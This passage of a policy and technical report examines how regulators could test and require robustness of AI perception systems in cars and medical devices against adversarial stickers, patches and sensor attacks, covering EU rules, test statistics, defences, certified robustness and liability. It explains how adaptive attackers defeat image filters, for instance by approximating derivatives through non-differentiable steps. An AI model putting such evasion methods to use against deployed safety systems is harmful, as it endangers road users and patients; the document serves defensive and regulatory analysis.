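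The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of duties. Negotiations failed on 28 April (MedTech Europe, 2026), but the two sides reached a deal on the night of 6 May that adopted the Council's position. The final text keeps the AI Act's requirements in addition to product law, citing risks specific to AI, including "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties".

The same reasoning would apply to machinery, yet the deal moved machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe attributes that exemption to sustained pressure from Germany, so the different treatment seems to reflect politics more than any difference in risk. The terms for machinery are also firmer than those for cars, because the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

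Device makers received a smaller concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit AI Act duties because a Section A law gives equal or better protection. The duties it may limit include those in Article 15. The Commission would find it hard to show that the current device regulation offers equal protection against adversarial examples.

### What the delay leaves out

The Omnibus moved the start date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some biometric systems, must comply from 2 December 2027. The stated reason for the delay was that standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready.

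Many devices will be exempt even after August 2028. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A skin-cancer device first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years, however easily ink misleads it. The exemption could also discourage manufacturers from fixing this weakness, because if retraining the network to ignore ink counts as a significant change, they would have to make the whole product comply with the Act.

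The device laws may change before then. Taylor Wessing reports that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make them the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. If legislators adopt it in time, Article 15 may never apply to medical devices in its present form.

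## Could a test show that a perception system is robust enough?

Neither the AI Act nor the UN vehicle rules set a pass mark for adversarial attacks, so a regulator that wanted one would also have to design the test. A test can measure fairly well how a product performs against a known set of attacks, but it gives much less information about how the product would perform against a new attack designed for it. This makes a robustness test harder to write than a brake test.

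### What a test protocol has to fix

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a sticker can hide a stop sign from an automated driving system. The test first needs a threat model, in particular how much the tester knows about the car. A tester who has the network's weights will usually find a stronger sticker, but a transfer attack, which is developed on a different network, is closer to what most outsiders could do. Access to the weights is still plausible, since a security professional has already taken apart the model file of a street camera in use.

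The protocol also has to list the attacks or explain how the tester creates them. Published success rates are a poor guide for choosing attacks. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) compared the networks that researchers usually attack with more general ones and found the usual ones significantly easier to fool. A sticker chosen because it fooled those networks might have no effect on a production car, which would then pass because the test was weak.

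The test conditions matter just as much. In simulations by Hamon and Junklewitz, patches worked 70% of the time on average. When the researchers also varied the patch's angle and hue and the picture's brightness, saturation and perspective, the rate fell to between 7% and 18%. In their laboratory, a small change in camera angle made a patch on a real stop sign fail. An average over many conditions will therefore make a car look robust, but an attacker can choose a junction and a time of day that suit the patch, so the tester should report the results for each condition separately.

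The metric should count whole approaches to the sign, because a car that remembers signs may stop even if its detector misses the sign in most frames. An approach would count as a failure if the car crossed the stop line.

Someone then has to choose the pass mark. TÜV Nord (2022), a German testing company, points out that a test can estimate how often an AI system goes wrong, but the authorities have to decide whether that risk is tolerable. In 2021 the UN's cybersecurity experts decided against a global technical regulation because acceptance criteria were hard to define, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The criteria would depend on how each vehicle was equipped. For example, a car with a stored map can tolerate a much worse sign detector than a car that relies on its camera.

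Finally, the result depends on the tester's skill. Hamon and Junklewitz had expertise in both AI and security, but they spent much of their time rewriting published attack code and never found a reliable way to make patches that worked on a real sign. A laboratory with the same difficulties would pass almost any product. One safeguard would be to have each team first attack a reference system with a known weakness, because a team's failure to break a new car is little evidence that the car is robust if the team can't break the reference system either.

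### What 299 clean runs would show

Suppose the tester draws stickers at random from a large set and drives the car towards each one once. If the car's true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the tester needs enough runs that a car with a 1% failure rate would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

$$(1-0.01)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

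The answer is 299 runs with no failures. If each run takes five minutes, that is about 25 hours on a test track for one function in one set of conditions. Stricter limits quickly become impractical:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failures allowed | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 0 | 29 |
| 1% or more | 0 | 299 |
| 1% or more | 1 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 0 | 2,995 |

The zero-failure rule also often fails good products. A car with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Its manufacturer would want to try again, but repeated attempts undermine the test. A car with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt and about a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20. The tester would have to count every attempt, including those the manufacturer made in private at the same laboratory.

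The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is unlikely if the tester reuses stickers. In the test on four production cars, each attack worked either in all three runs or in none. Suppose a laboratory uses 13 stickers and drives towards each 23 times, which also makes 299 runs. If every sticker either always works or never works, those runs amount to only 13 independent trials. If no attack succeeds, the test then shows only that fewer than about 21% of such stickers work.

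Even a perfect sample describes only the set it came from, and an adaptive attacker doesn't choose from that set at random. Suppose 0.5% of all possible stickers would fool the car. An attacker who can try 1,000 random candidates on a copy of the network has a 99% chance of finding one that works, and then puts up only that one. The car could have a failure rate of 0.5% in the test and close to 100% against this attacker. In practice the attacker would need far fewer tries, because they can use the network's derivatives to work out which changes to make.

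### How defences pass one test and fail the next

Many defences against patches clean up the image before it reaches the network. One kind of filter smooths areas with dense, noisy detail, since computed patches often look like noise. The developers try the filter on existing patches, most of which stop working, and report a success. But whoever made those patches designed them for a network without a filter. An adaptive attacker includes the filter, g, in the optimisation:

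$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; L(\theta,\; g(x+\delta),\; y)$$

The search now favours patches that survive the filter, such as ones with larger and smoother shapes.

Some filters seem to prevent this search as well. A filter that rounds pixel values, for example, has no useful derivative, so the usual step-by-step method gets stuck and the defence looks strong. The attacker can get around this by applying the real filter when computing the network's output, but pretending the filter changes nothing when computing the derivative. The resulting derivative is approximate, but often good enough to find a working attack.

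In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this and similar methods on nine new defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making derivatives hard to use, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 more defences, even though their developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. The same year, Chiang and colleagues showed that simple white-box attacks broke most existing filters against patches.

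Even careful developers can overestimate their own defence. To test it adaptively, they have to try hard to break it, and they can't easily tell whether an attack failed because the defence is good or because the attack was poor. Mathematical guarantees avoid this problem, but only for narrowly defined changes to the input. For everything else, a regulator should give little weight to a manufacturer's report that its defence stops published patches. An independent tester needs to know how the defence works and have time to design an attack against it.

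### Three ways to run the test

A regulator could test each product against a fixed catalogue of adversarial patterns, pay experts to attack it within a set budget, or run attacks in simulation and check some of them on a track.

| | Fixed catalogue | Expert attack | Simulation and track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | High, since any laboratory can print the same patterns | Low, since results depend on the team | High in simulation, lower on the track |
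| Cost | Low for each car | High for each car, with specialists working for weeks | High to set up, low for each further simulated run |
| Secrecy | Lost at the first test, because the car's cameras can record the patterns | Hardly needed, since the team designs new attacks | Needed only for the patterns in the final track test |
| How soon manufacturers could train to the test | At the next retraining | Slowly, by learning a team's habits | Quickly, if they have the same simulator and patterns |

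A catalogue is the easiest option to fit into existing rules, especially under US self-certification. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) suggests what an entry could look like. The researchers placed printed patches under traffic lights to make a detector report red as green. They tested the patches on a portable construction-site light in the laboratory and on fixed lights in a test area. A test centre could copy both setups.

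A catalogue would become outdated, however. The stickers from 2018 and 2019 had no effect on most of the functions in the four-car test, so most cars would already pass a catalogue based on them. A regulator could slow this by publishing only the method and printing new patterns for each test, but laboratories would then get slightly different results for the same car. The UN's work on ordinary driving scenarios has also moved away from a fixed collection. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments*, a November 2025 workshop in Paris shifted from a scenario database to a tool for sharing the information needed to create scenarios.

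In an expert attack test, the regulator might give two specialists a car, the network's weights and four weeks. If they find no working attack, the result shows only that this team failed to find one with this access and in this much time. But it does cover the adaptive attacker, whom the other tests leave out. The test is weaker if the manufacturer chooses and pays the team, because the manufacturer then has a reason to pick one that won't try too hard. The regulator should therefore set the budget and approve the testers.

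A tester can do thousands of runs in simulation, including runs in which software keeps improving the attack, and then print the most effective patterns to try on the track. The track runs are too few to measure a low failure rate, but they can show whether the simulator is accurate. If patterns that fool the system half the time in simulation fool it nine times out of ten on the track, the simulated failure rates are too low to rely on.

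A simulator can also leave out the process that an attack exploits. The pulsed light and heat lamps acted on the electronics that turn a raw signal into an image, but many simulators produce the finished image directly. A cheap intermediate step is to point the production camera at a screen on a bench, so that the camera's own electronics process the picture. This works for testing stickers but not lidar, which needs real reflections.

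These designs work best together. Experts could use the simulator to find attacks, try them on the track, and add those that work to a catalogue for testing later software versions.

### The German audit project

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British standards body) has made the most detailed attempt to write such an audit, working with the car-parts supplier ZF and a testing company from the TÜV group. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) describes the project's aim as developing general requirements for AI in vehicles, along with matching test methods and tools.

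In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues explain that they wrote 50 requirements and tried out three of them. They trained a network to classify 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The first requirement covered worst-case performance, and they set the pass mark at 90% accuracy, purely as an example. The network failed both times, reaching 79% in simulated heavy rain and 21% under a digital attack.

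The same network passed the other two requirements, that the training and test images be independent and that its decisions depend on the sign and not on the background. A manufacturer could therefore have good records and a sensible explanation of how its network works, and still sell a product that is easy to fool.

Because the 90% mark applies to an average, it can also hide a dangerous failure. If the rain test's 2,580 images were split equally among the 43 signs, a network that misread every stop sign and nothing else would score 97.7% and pass. A real standard would need a separate mark for each sign that matters for safety.

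The project altered image files and did not test any hardware, though Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks are the larger threat and more important to test. Of ten functions, they chose a display that shows signs to the driver, partly because it was simple. They set aside collision avoidance, which needs larger models and has less data available.

A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was meant to produce concrete test criteria by September 2024, according to B2B Cyber Security. eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* describes laboratory simulations of attacks on a current sign-recognition system. ADVISORI's *Digital attack surfaces in the car* reports that the project developed a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria.

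In January 2025 the office submitted BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to the UN working party on automated vehicles. Judging by its title, the guideline helps companies and auditors work out their own requirements and does not set a common pass mark. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the office also published a draft framework for auditing all kinds of AI and took comments until 31 August. A framework that general is unlikely to specify how many stickers a car's perception system must withstand.

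Any test should include an attack described in BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, in which attackers project a traffic sign onto a building or show one on an electronic billboard. The camera identifies it as it would a metal sign, so a more accurate classifier doesn't help. The car has to use context to work out that the sign doesn't apply. A test made up only of strange-looking patterns would miss this attack, although the attack is similar to the printed images that Chakraborty and Chen ranked as most likely to occur.

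### France, the Joint Research Centre and NIST

France's PRISSMA project, which ran from April 2021 to April 2024, designed a method for evaluating automated transport systems that use AI. In *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues based the security part of this method on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. An evaluation under that scheme starts from a written statement of what the product protects, the threats it must withstand and the assumptions about its surroundings.

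Bannour and colleagues want to set as many security requirements as possible in advance. If every manufacturer can meet an objective in its own way, evaluators must design a new evaluation for each product, and nobody can compare the results. This is a fair objection to leaving everything to expert attackers. The project's solution is a catalogue of requirements for standard components, which evaluators supplement after analysing the risks of the particular system. For large systems that change daily, such as traffic control centres, Bannour and colleagues prefer audits to exhaustive technical tests.

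This document sets out objectives and evaluation tasks but does not report attacks on vehicles. Douchain and Arbaretier (2023) describe *Support to Validation and Approval* as an initial reflection on approving such systems, with tests in simulated, controlled and real environments. The work has reached the UN only as a contribution to discussion. France presented PRISSMA there in 2021 (GlobalAutoRegs). In January 2025 it submitted a paper on evaluating and certifying transport systems with AI components (GlobalAutoRegs, *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*, 2025).

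The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has done more work with physical objects, though it began with written proposals. *Testing and certification of automated vehicles (AV) including cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (Baldini, 2020) recommended common measures of how much of an AI system's behaviour a test covers, and a shared European database of driving scenarios. For the JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), researchers put a sticker on a stop sign that made a recognition system read the sign as the end of a speed limit. The brief argues that vehicle tests have to take such weaknesses into account.

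In a later study, Hamon and Junklewitz tested a research network rather than a car, using a real stop sign, an ordinary Canon camera and patches printed on office paper. They concluded that the tools for analysing and countering physical attacks on individual models did not yet exist, and recommended shared attack libraries and benchmarks, which would directly help a test laboratory.

NIST's main contribution is a taxonomy that gives regulators precise terms for what an attacker knows and wants, but it sets no test procedure or pass mark for cars. In 2024 NIST also released Dioptra, free software for running attacks on models and recording the results. Dioptra can make digital tests easier to repeat, but testing a physical attack still requires printing the patch and driving the car.

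Countries seem unlikely to agree on a test soon. In January 2026, the UN's group on AI in vehicles was still working on definitions and a collection of use cases. Canada's representative urged the experts not to consider regulation mature enough yet, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*.

### Crash test or penetration test?

Crash tests are an attractive precedent because they clearly made cars safer. Every car hits the same kind of barrier at the same speed, and buyers can compare the scores. Manufacturers know the test in advance and design for it. This is mostly good because a body that protects a dummy from the barrier also protects a person in many other collisions.

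Even so, manufacturers sometimes improve only what the test measures. After a US insurers' institute began testing crashes that hit the front corner on the driver's side, some manufacturers strengthened only that side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating.

This problem is much worse with neural networks. A network can learn to ignore the 50 patches in a catalogue and remain vulnerable to one that isn't in it, even if nobody at the company intended to cheat. Crash testing is still a good model for accidental problems, such as graffiti, dirt and faded signs, because a fixed set of examples resembles what cars will encounter.

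For deliberate attacks, penetration testing is the better precedent, because the tester adapts to the product as an attacker would, but it usually gives no score. The Common Criteria partly solve this, since evaluators rate an attack by the effort it takes, much as engineers do under ISO/SAE 21434. For cars, the pass mark would then be a level of effort instead of a failure rate. A car might pass if a skilled team with a month and the network's weights couldn't make it run a stop sign in more than one approach in ten. Setting the pass mark would still be a political choice, but it would be defined in terms of an attacker.

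Whether full Common Criteria certification suits AI is disputed. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) warns that it may be difficult for AI systems that keep changing. The paper recommends SESIP, a lighter scheme in which the evaluator examines one well-defined AI component in a fixed configuration, including how the manufacturer updates and retrains it. GlobalPlatform publishes SESIP, so it has an interest in the scheme's adoption. Evaluating a component also gives only a model-level result.

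Retraining can create new weaknesses in any design, and a car may receive several software updates a year. In 2020, Baldini called for faster ways to test updates before they reach vehicles. Repeating a month of expert work for every update would be too expensive. A practical rule might be to rerun previously successful attacks after each update, and to bring the experts back when the manufacturer retrains the network or changes a sensor.

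## Can any defence give a regulator something to require?

Researchers have proposed many defences, but few specifically for vehicles or robots. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*. Of the 115 that dealt with defences, only 33 were specific to autonomous systems. They argue that a usable defence has to work in real time, adapt to new attacks, be interpretable and use computing power efficiently. For a regulator to require a defence, an inspector must also be able to check that the product has it, and it must not make the product more dangerous when nobody is attacking it.

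### Training the network on attacks

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training process. The developer looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of training images x with correct labels y, the developer searches the allowed set S for the change δ that raises the loss L most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. A ten-step search means training takes roughly ten times as much computation, but it doesn't slow the finished network.

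Chen and colleagues tried a simpler version, retraining networks on images they had already attacked. Training openpilot's distance network on a mixture of four kinds of altered image cut its average error within 20 metres from 34.45 metres to 5.84 under the strongest attack. A stop-sign detector trained the same way found 95% of signs under a fast white-box attack, up from 61%, and 89% under RP2 stickers, up from 84%.

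Training on only one kind of attack could make a detector worse at handling other disturbances. A detector retrained only on RP2 stickers still found about 60% of signs under the fast attack, but with random noise it found 55%, down from 63% before retraining.

The mixed training also gave the distance network a new fault. Random noise had barely affected its estimates for cars 60 to 80 metres ahead, but after the training it caused an average error of −43 metres. A car 70 metres away would seem to be only 27 metres away, which could make the vehicle behind brake hard on a motorway. The error at that range stayed below 1.5 metres under the other three attacks, so this may be a quirk of one test, but a regulator who checked only nearby cars would have missed it.

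The group drew its training and test sets from the same pool of attacked images, so the results don't cover adaptive attacks on the retrained network.

### Spotting the attack

Detection methods inspect the image for signs of an attack. Some look for a patch and blank it out before the network processes the image, while others raise an alarm and leave the response to the car.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences on 11 object detectors and scored each detector from 0 to 100 on how well it found people. Patches that hide people reduced the average score to 31, and the best three filters, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76.

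Adaptive attacks then got past many of the filters. PAD held up well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to its large image-segmentation model, whose derivatives are hard for an attacker to use. Better attacks later defeated earlier defences with the same advantage, so PAD's resistance may not last. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 400 metres. In tests with printed patches, it tended to mistake people for patches and blank them out.

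Filters need regular updates as well. When the group retrained several of them on a larger collection of patches, their scores rose by 15 points on average. One filter's score went from 8 to 38 against a T-shirt pattern that wasn't in the collection. A filter's value in a five-year-old car would therefore depend on whether the manufacturer had kept collecting new patches.

*AdROD* (2026) describes a way to make adaptive attacks harder by generating many versions of a detector's weights. The attacker needs a single patch that hides an object from all of them, and disagreement between the versions can reveal the attack. In the experiments, patches became weaker as they had to fool more versions. Trying to make the versions agree didn't help the attacker, because this conflicted with hiding the object. The developers ran these attacks on their own defence, so an independent team might find stronger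 ones.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether images are consistent across three cameras with overlapping views, and between each camera's latest frame and the one before. It labels the scene as normal or as one of three known attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects added to the image file. The approach suits attacks on the sensor signal, which often look different from one camera or frame to the next. The detector would probably miss a sticker on a sign, because the sticker is physically there in every view.

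False alarms are a problem for any detector that runs all the time. A camera that takes 20 frames a second records 72,000 an hour. If the detector wrongly raises an alarm on one frame in 1,000, the car gets 72 false alarms an hour. The system could wait for several suspicious frames in a row before reacting, but it might then miss an attack that comes and goes. In Sahu and colleagues' simulations, intermittent attacks caused severe driving failures.

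### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a widely used guarantee for randomised smoothing, one form of certified robustness. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. A small deliberate change has little effect on this vote because the random noise drowns it out. The label provably stays the same for any change smaller than

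$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

- R is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in the image.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where each number in the image runs from 0 to 1.
- pA is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, or a lower bound on it.
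- pB is the probability of the runner-up label, or an upper bound on it.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean.

Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326, so R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

Now take a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes every value by 0.5. Each pixel has three values, which makes 7,500 in total, so the size of the change is

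$$\sqrt{7{,}500 \times 0.5^2} \approx 43.3$$

This is about 37 times the certified radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover the patch. It doesn't even cover changing a single pixel from black to white, a change of size √3, or about 1.73. To cover the whole patch with the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 19, and noise that strong would leave nothing recognisable in the image.

Even moderate noise reduces accuracy. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' networks were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. At a radius of 1.0, the best network gave a correct and guaranteed label for only 37% of the photographs.

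The method is also slow. It typically needs tens of thousands of network runs per image, according to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They cut the computation nearly tenfold, and by up to 494 times on small computers such as a Raspberry Pi. Speed may therefore stop being the main obstacle to using the method in a car, but the guarantee still wouldn't cover a sticker.

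Smoothing is better suited to altered medical files, since a forger usually wants a change that no clinician will notice. Even for these files, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that the certified radius is often too small to rule out every invisible change.

They also point out that a certificate does not show that the label is right. If an attacker has already altered an image enough to get the wrong label, the system may certify it. A network that gave the same answer to every image could certify all of them. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guaranteed" will lead users to neglect other protection, so a partial guarantee may not be better than none. A regulator should therefore ask for certified accuracy, which counts only labels that are both correct and guaranteed.

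### Guarantees against patches

Patch certificates measure the attacker's power by area. The attacker can change pixels as much as they like, but only inside a region of limited size. Many of these certificates build on PatchCleanser, a 2022 method that blanks out parts of the image with masks. The developer chooses the masks so that at least one of them will cover the patch wherever it is, and then tests whether the network f gives the correct label y under every pair of masks:

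$$f(x \odot M_1 \odot M_2) = y \quad \text{for all } M_1, M_2$$

Here x ⊙ M is the image x with the area under mask M blanked out. Suppose the original image passes this test and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask covers the patch completely, and with that mask in place, the network outputs y whatever second mask the system adds. A wrong label cannot be the output for every second mask, because one of those masks will cover the patch and the network will then output y. The system can therefore recover the correct label, whatever the attacker prints on the patch.

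*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to images that may already contain a patch when they reach the system. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of network runs by using one round of masks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (HiCert, 2025) guarantees a warning about the patch but doesn't try to recover the label. The table gives results on ImageNet for one square patch covering about 2% of the picture.

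| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing for patches, as tested by Zhou and colleagues | 71.4% | 41.2% | Correct label |
| PatchCURE, as tested by Zhou and colleagues | 81.4% | 53.4% | Correct label |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | Correct label, with certificates possible for patched images too |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | Correct label |
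| HiCert | – | 70.1% to 73.6% | Warning |

The groups used different networks and training, so the defences alone don't explain the differences between rows. MRCert's lower figure also reflects a harder task. When Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images, PatchCURE gave the right label for 62.2% of the patched versions but could certify none of them. MRCert gave the right label for 49% and certified about a quarter.

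These guarantees assume a small patch, and usually only one. If a stop sign 75 cm wide filled the picture, the 2% patch would be a square sticker about 11 cm wide. The 2018 attack on road signs used several stickers, so a certificate for one patch would not cover it. Zhou and colleagues tested two rival methods against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels on a picture of 224 by 224, and neither could certify any image.

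All these results are for classifiers, but a car needs a detector. *LipSSD* (2026) explains why detectors are harder to certify. A detector outputs a varying number of boxes, each with a position and a score, and then discards some of them, so a proof has to cover every step.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides one of the few patch certificates for object detectors. The system draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image, blanks out one side of each line and looks for objects on the other. Any line that misses the patch leaves one side without it. The proof requires the patch's size, but running the system does not. The system loses only about 1% of ordinary performance and certifies two to six times as many objects as the previous method.

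However, the proof covers only attacks that use a single patch to hide an object, and an object counts as found even if the box covers only part of it. The previous method certified only about 10% of objects in one dataset and 30% in another, even with a small patch far from the object.

In Zheng and colleagues' 2025 comparison, ObjectSeeker scored 69 and 71 on two detectors under one strong attack, while NutNet, which offers no guarantee, scored 87 and 86. ObjectSeeker lost less than half a point when the attacker added a second patch, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. A regulator couldn't use these scores to set a certified detection rate, because they come from one attack and aren't guaranteed minimums.

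### The price in ordinary accuracy

Nearly all driving takes place without an attack, so even a small loss of ordinary accuracy can outweigh a large gain in robustness. Let q be the share of encounters that involve an attack, b the reduction in the failure rate during attacks, and c the increase in the failure rate the rest of the time. The defence prevents more failures than it causes only if

$$q\,b > (1-q)\,c$$

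Suppose a defence cuts a system's failure rate under attack from 100% to 50%, but makes it miss another 1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions. The defence then reduces total failures only if more than one encounter in 51 is an attack. If a fleet meets a million pedestrians and ten of them wear an adversarial pattern, the defence prevents five missed detections and causes about 10,000.

Most of those 10,000 misses would do no harm, because the car would detect the person in the next frame. An attack can hide someone for longer, so each failure under attack is more dangerous. But even if it were 100 times as dangerous, finding those five people would only make up for 500 ordinary misses, far fewer than 10,000. A rule that required robustness despite that many misses could kill people on normal roads to protect against attacks that hardly ever happen.

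Some defences reduce ordinary accuracy much more than others. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, ordinary accuracy was about ten percentage points lower with smoothing for patches than with masking. CertMask lost only 0.3 points compared with an undefended network. A regulator could therefore set a minimum for ordinary performance first and count robustness only if the product still meets it. The minimum should apply separately to night driving, distant objects and pedestrians. For a medical device, the same check would cover missed disease and false alarms in ordinary patients.

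### Designing the system to survive a wrong answer

The last family of defences accepts that an attack will sometimes fool the network, and tries to stop the error from causing a crash. One way is to use sensors that work on different principles and compare what they report. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each sensor, independently of the others:

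| The car brakes if | Chance that a hiding attack works | Chance that an appearing attack works |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports an object | 1% | 19% |
| Both of two sensors report it | 19% | 1% |
| At least two of three sensors report it | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With two sensors, increasing protection against one kind of attack weakens protection against the other. A third sensor helps protect against both. The real chances of a successful attack would be higher, because some attacks fool several sensors at once.

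The calculation also assumes that each sensor can influence the decision on its own, which isn't always true when a single network combines them. In simulation, Sahu and colleagues attacked only the cameras of two driving programs that also use other sensors. The programs' driving scores fell by up to 99%, although the other sensors still worked. The score combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and violations, so a low score can mean the car got stuck rather than crashed. The test used only one route, 1,130 metres long. Even so, the result shows that counting a car's sensors is not enough, and an inspector would need to disable or mislead one sensor and watch what the car does.

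A rule that required particular sensors would also exclude some existing designs. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that Tesla deliberately leaves out lidar and radar. A better rule would specify the outcome, for example that an attack that fools one sensor must not cause the car to hit a pedestrian, and let each manufacturer decide how to achieve it.

The car can also check whether objects are consistent over time. Remembering objects helps against attacks that hide them, but not against attacks that make false ones appear, so the car could also require a new object to appear in five frames before reacting. At 20 frames a second and 30 mph, this would delay braking by a quarter of a second, or about 3.4 metres, which could be too long if a child runs into the road. Maps avoid this delay for permanent signs and traffic lights, but not for pedestrians or temporary signs at road works.

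When these checks disagree, the car needs a cautious fallback. Sahu and colleagues suggest an alarm or a safe halt. But if every disagreement caused an immediate stop, an attacker could stop traffic with a cheap sensor attack. Slowing down and leaving more space would often be safer, with a full stop only if the disagreement continues and the car can reach a safe place. Medical devices have an easier fallback because they can usually prompt for another image or refer the patient to a doctor.

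### What a rule could ask for

System design is the strongest candidate for a binding requirement. An inspector can test it without predicting the attacker's pattern, and it also protects against dirt, glare and broken sensors. The other methods are more useful as evidence in a safety case or premarket file, if the manufacturer states their limits.

| Defence | Possible use | What the regulator could ask for |
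|---|---|---|
| Independent checks on safety-critical objects | Design feature | Tests in which one sensor fails or gives false data |
| Cautious fallback | Design feature | A defined response to disagreement, with the images saved for investigators |
| Adversarial training | Evidence | Results before and after training, by distance and lighting, with new attacks on the final network |
| Attack detection | Evidence | False alarms per hour, results under adaptive attack and a plan for updates |
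| Randomised smoothing | Evidence for small changes to medical image files | Certified accuracy, the radius and the loss of ordinary accuracy |
| Patch certificates for classifiers | Evidence | The size, shape and number of patches covered |
| Patch certificates for detectors | Not yet | – |

Before a regulator could require patch certificates for a car's detector, developers would need to show a useful certified detection rate on road scenes. The guarantee would have to cover several patches, including attacks that hide real objects and attacks that make false ones appear. The system would also have to run at the camera's frame rate with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

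## Who is liable when an attack causes harm?

No current defence removes the risk completely, so a court may one day have to decide who pays for an injury. Suppose a stranger puts an adversarial sticker on a stop sign. People can still read the sign, but an automated car fails to recognise it, drives through the junction and seriously injures a cyclist. The stranger is liable almost anywhere, but the police may never find the stranger, who may also have no money, so the cyclist will probably claim against the car's manufacturer.

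### The design-defect claim in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. The cyclist could claim negligence, meaning the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, or strict liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. In *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, a RAND research summary, Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues (2019) expect existing law to handle most claims over hacked cars. They were writing about ordinary hacking, but a design-defect claim doesn't depend on whether a sticker counts as hacking. The dispute over what R155 means by a "cyber threat" therefore matters much less in an American court.

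The cyclist would have to claim that the design was defective. A manufacturing defect means that one unit differs from what the company intended, and this car has the same neural network as every other car of its type.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test favours the cyclist, since most people expect a self-driving car to stop at a sign they can read. The manufacturer would reply that ordinary people have no settled expectations about adversarial patterns, and some courts reject the test for complex products on similar grounds.

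The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, and in many states the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design. In simplified form, the alternative was worth adopting if

$$c\,F < n\,L$$

Here c is its extra cost per car, F is the number of cars, n is the number of injuries it would prevent over the cars' lifetime, and L is the average loss from an injury. Suppose that checking signs against a stored map costs $20 per car, or $2 million for 100,000 cars. If the average loss from an injury is $500,000, the check is worth adopting when it prevents more than four injuries.

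Stickers alone might never cause four injuries, but a map also helps when a sign has fallen over or a tree hides it. The cyclist should therefore describe the defect broadly, as relying on a camera with no second source. The manufacturer would describe it narrowly, as failing to resist an attack that no one had carried out on a public road. The cyclist's choice of alternative design also matters, because if the cyclist proposed a patch filter that made the car miss more pedestrians, the manufacturer could argue that its original design was safer.

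### Do published attacks make the sticker foreseeable?

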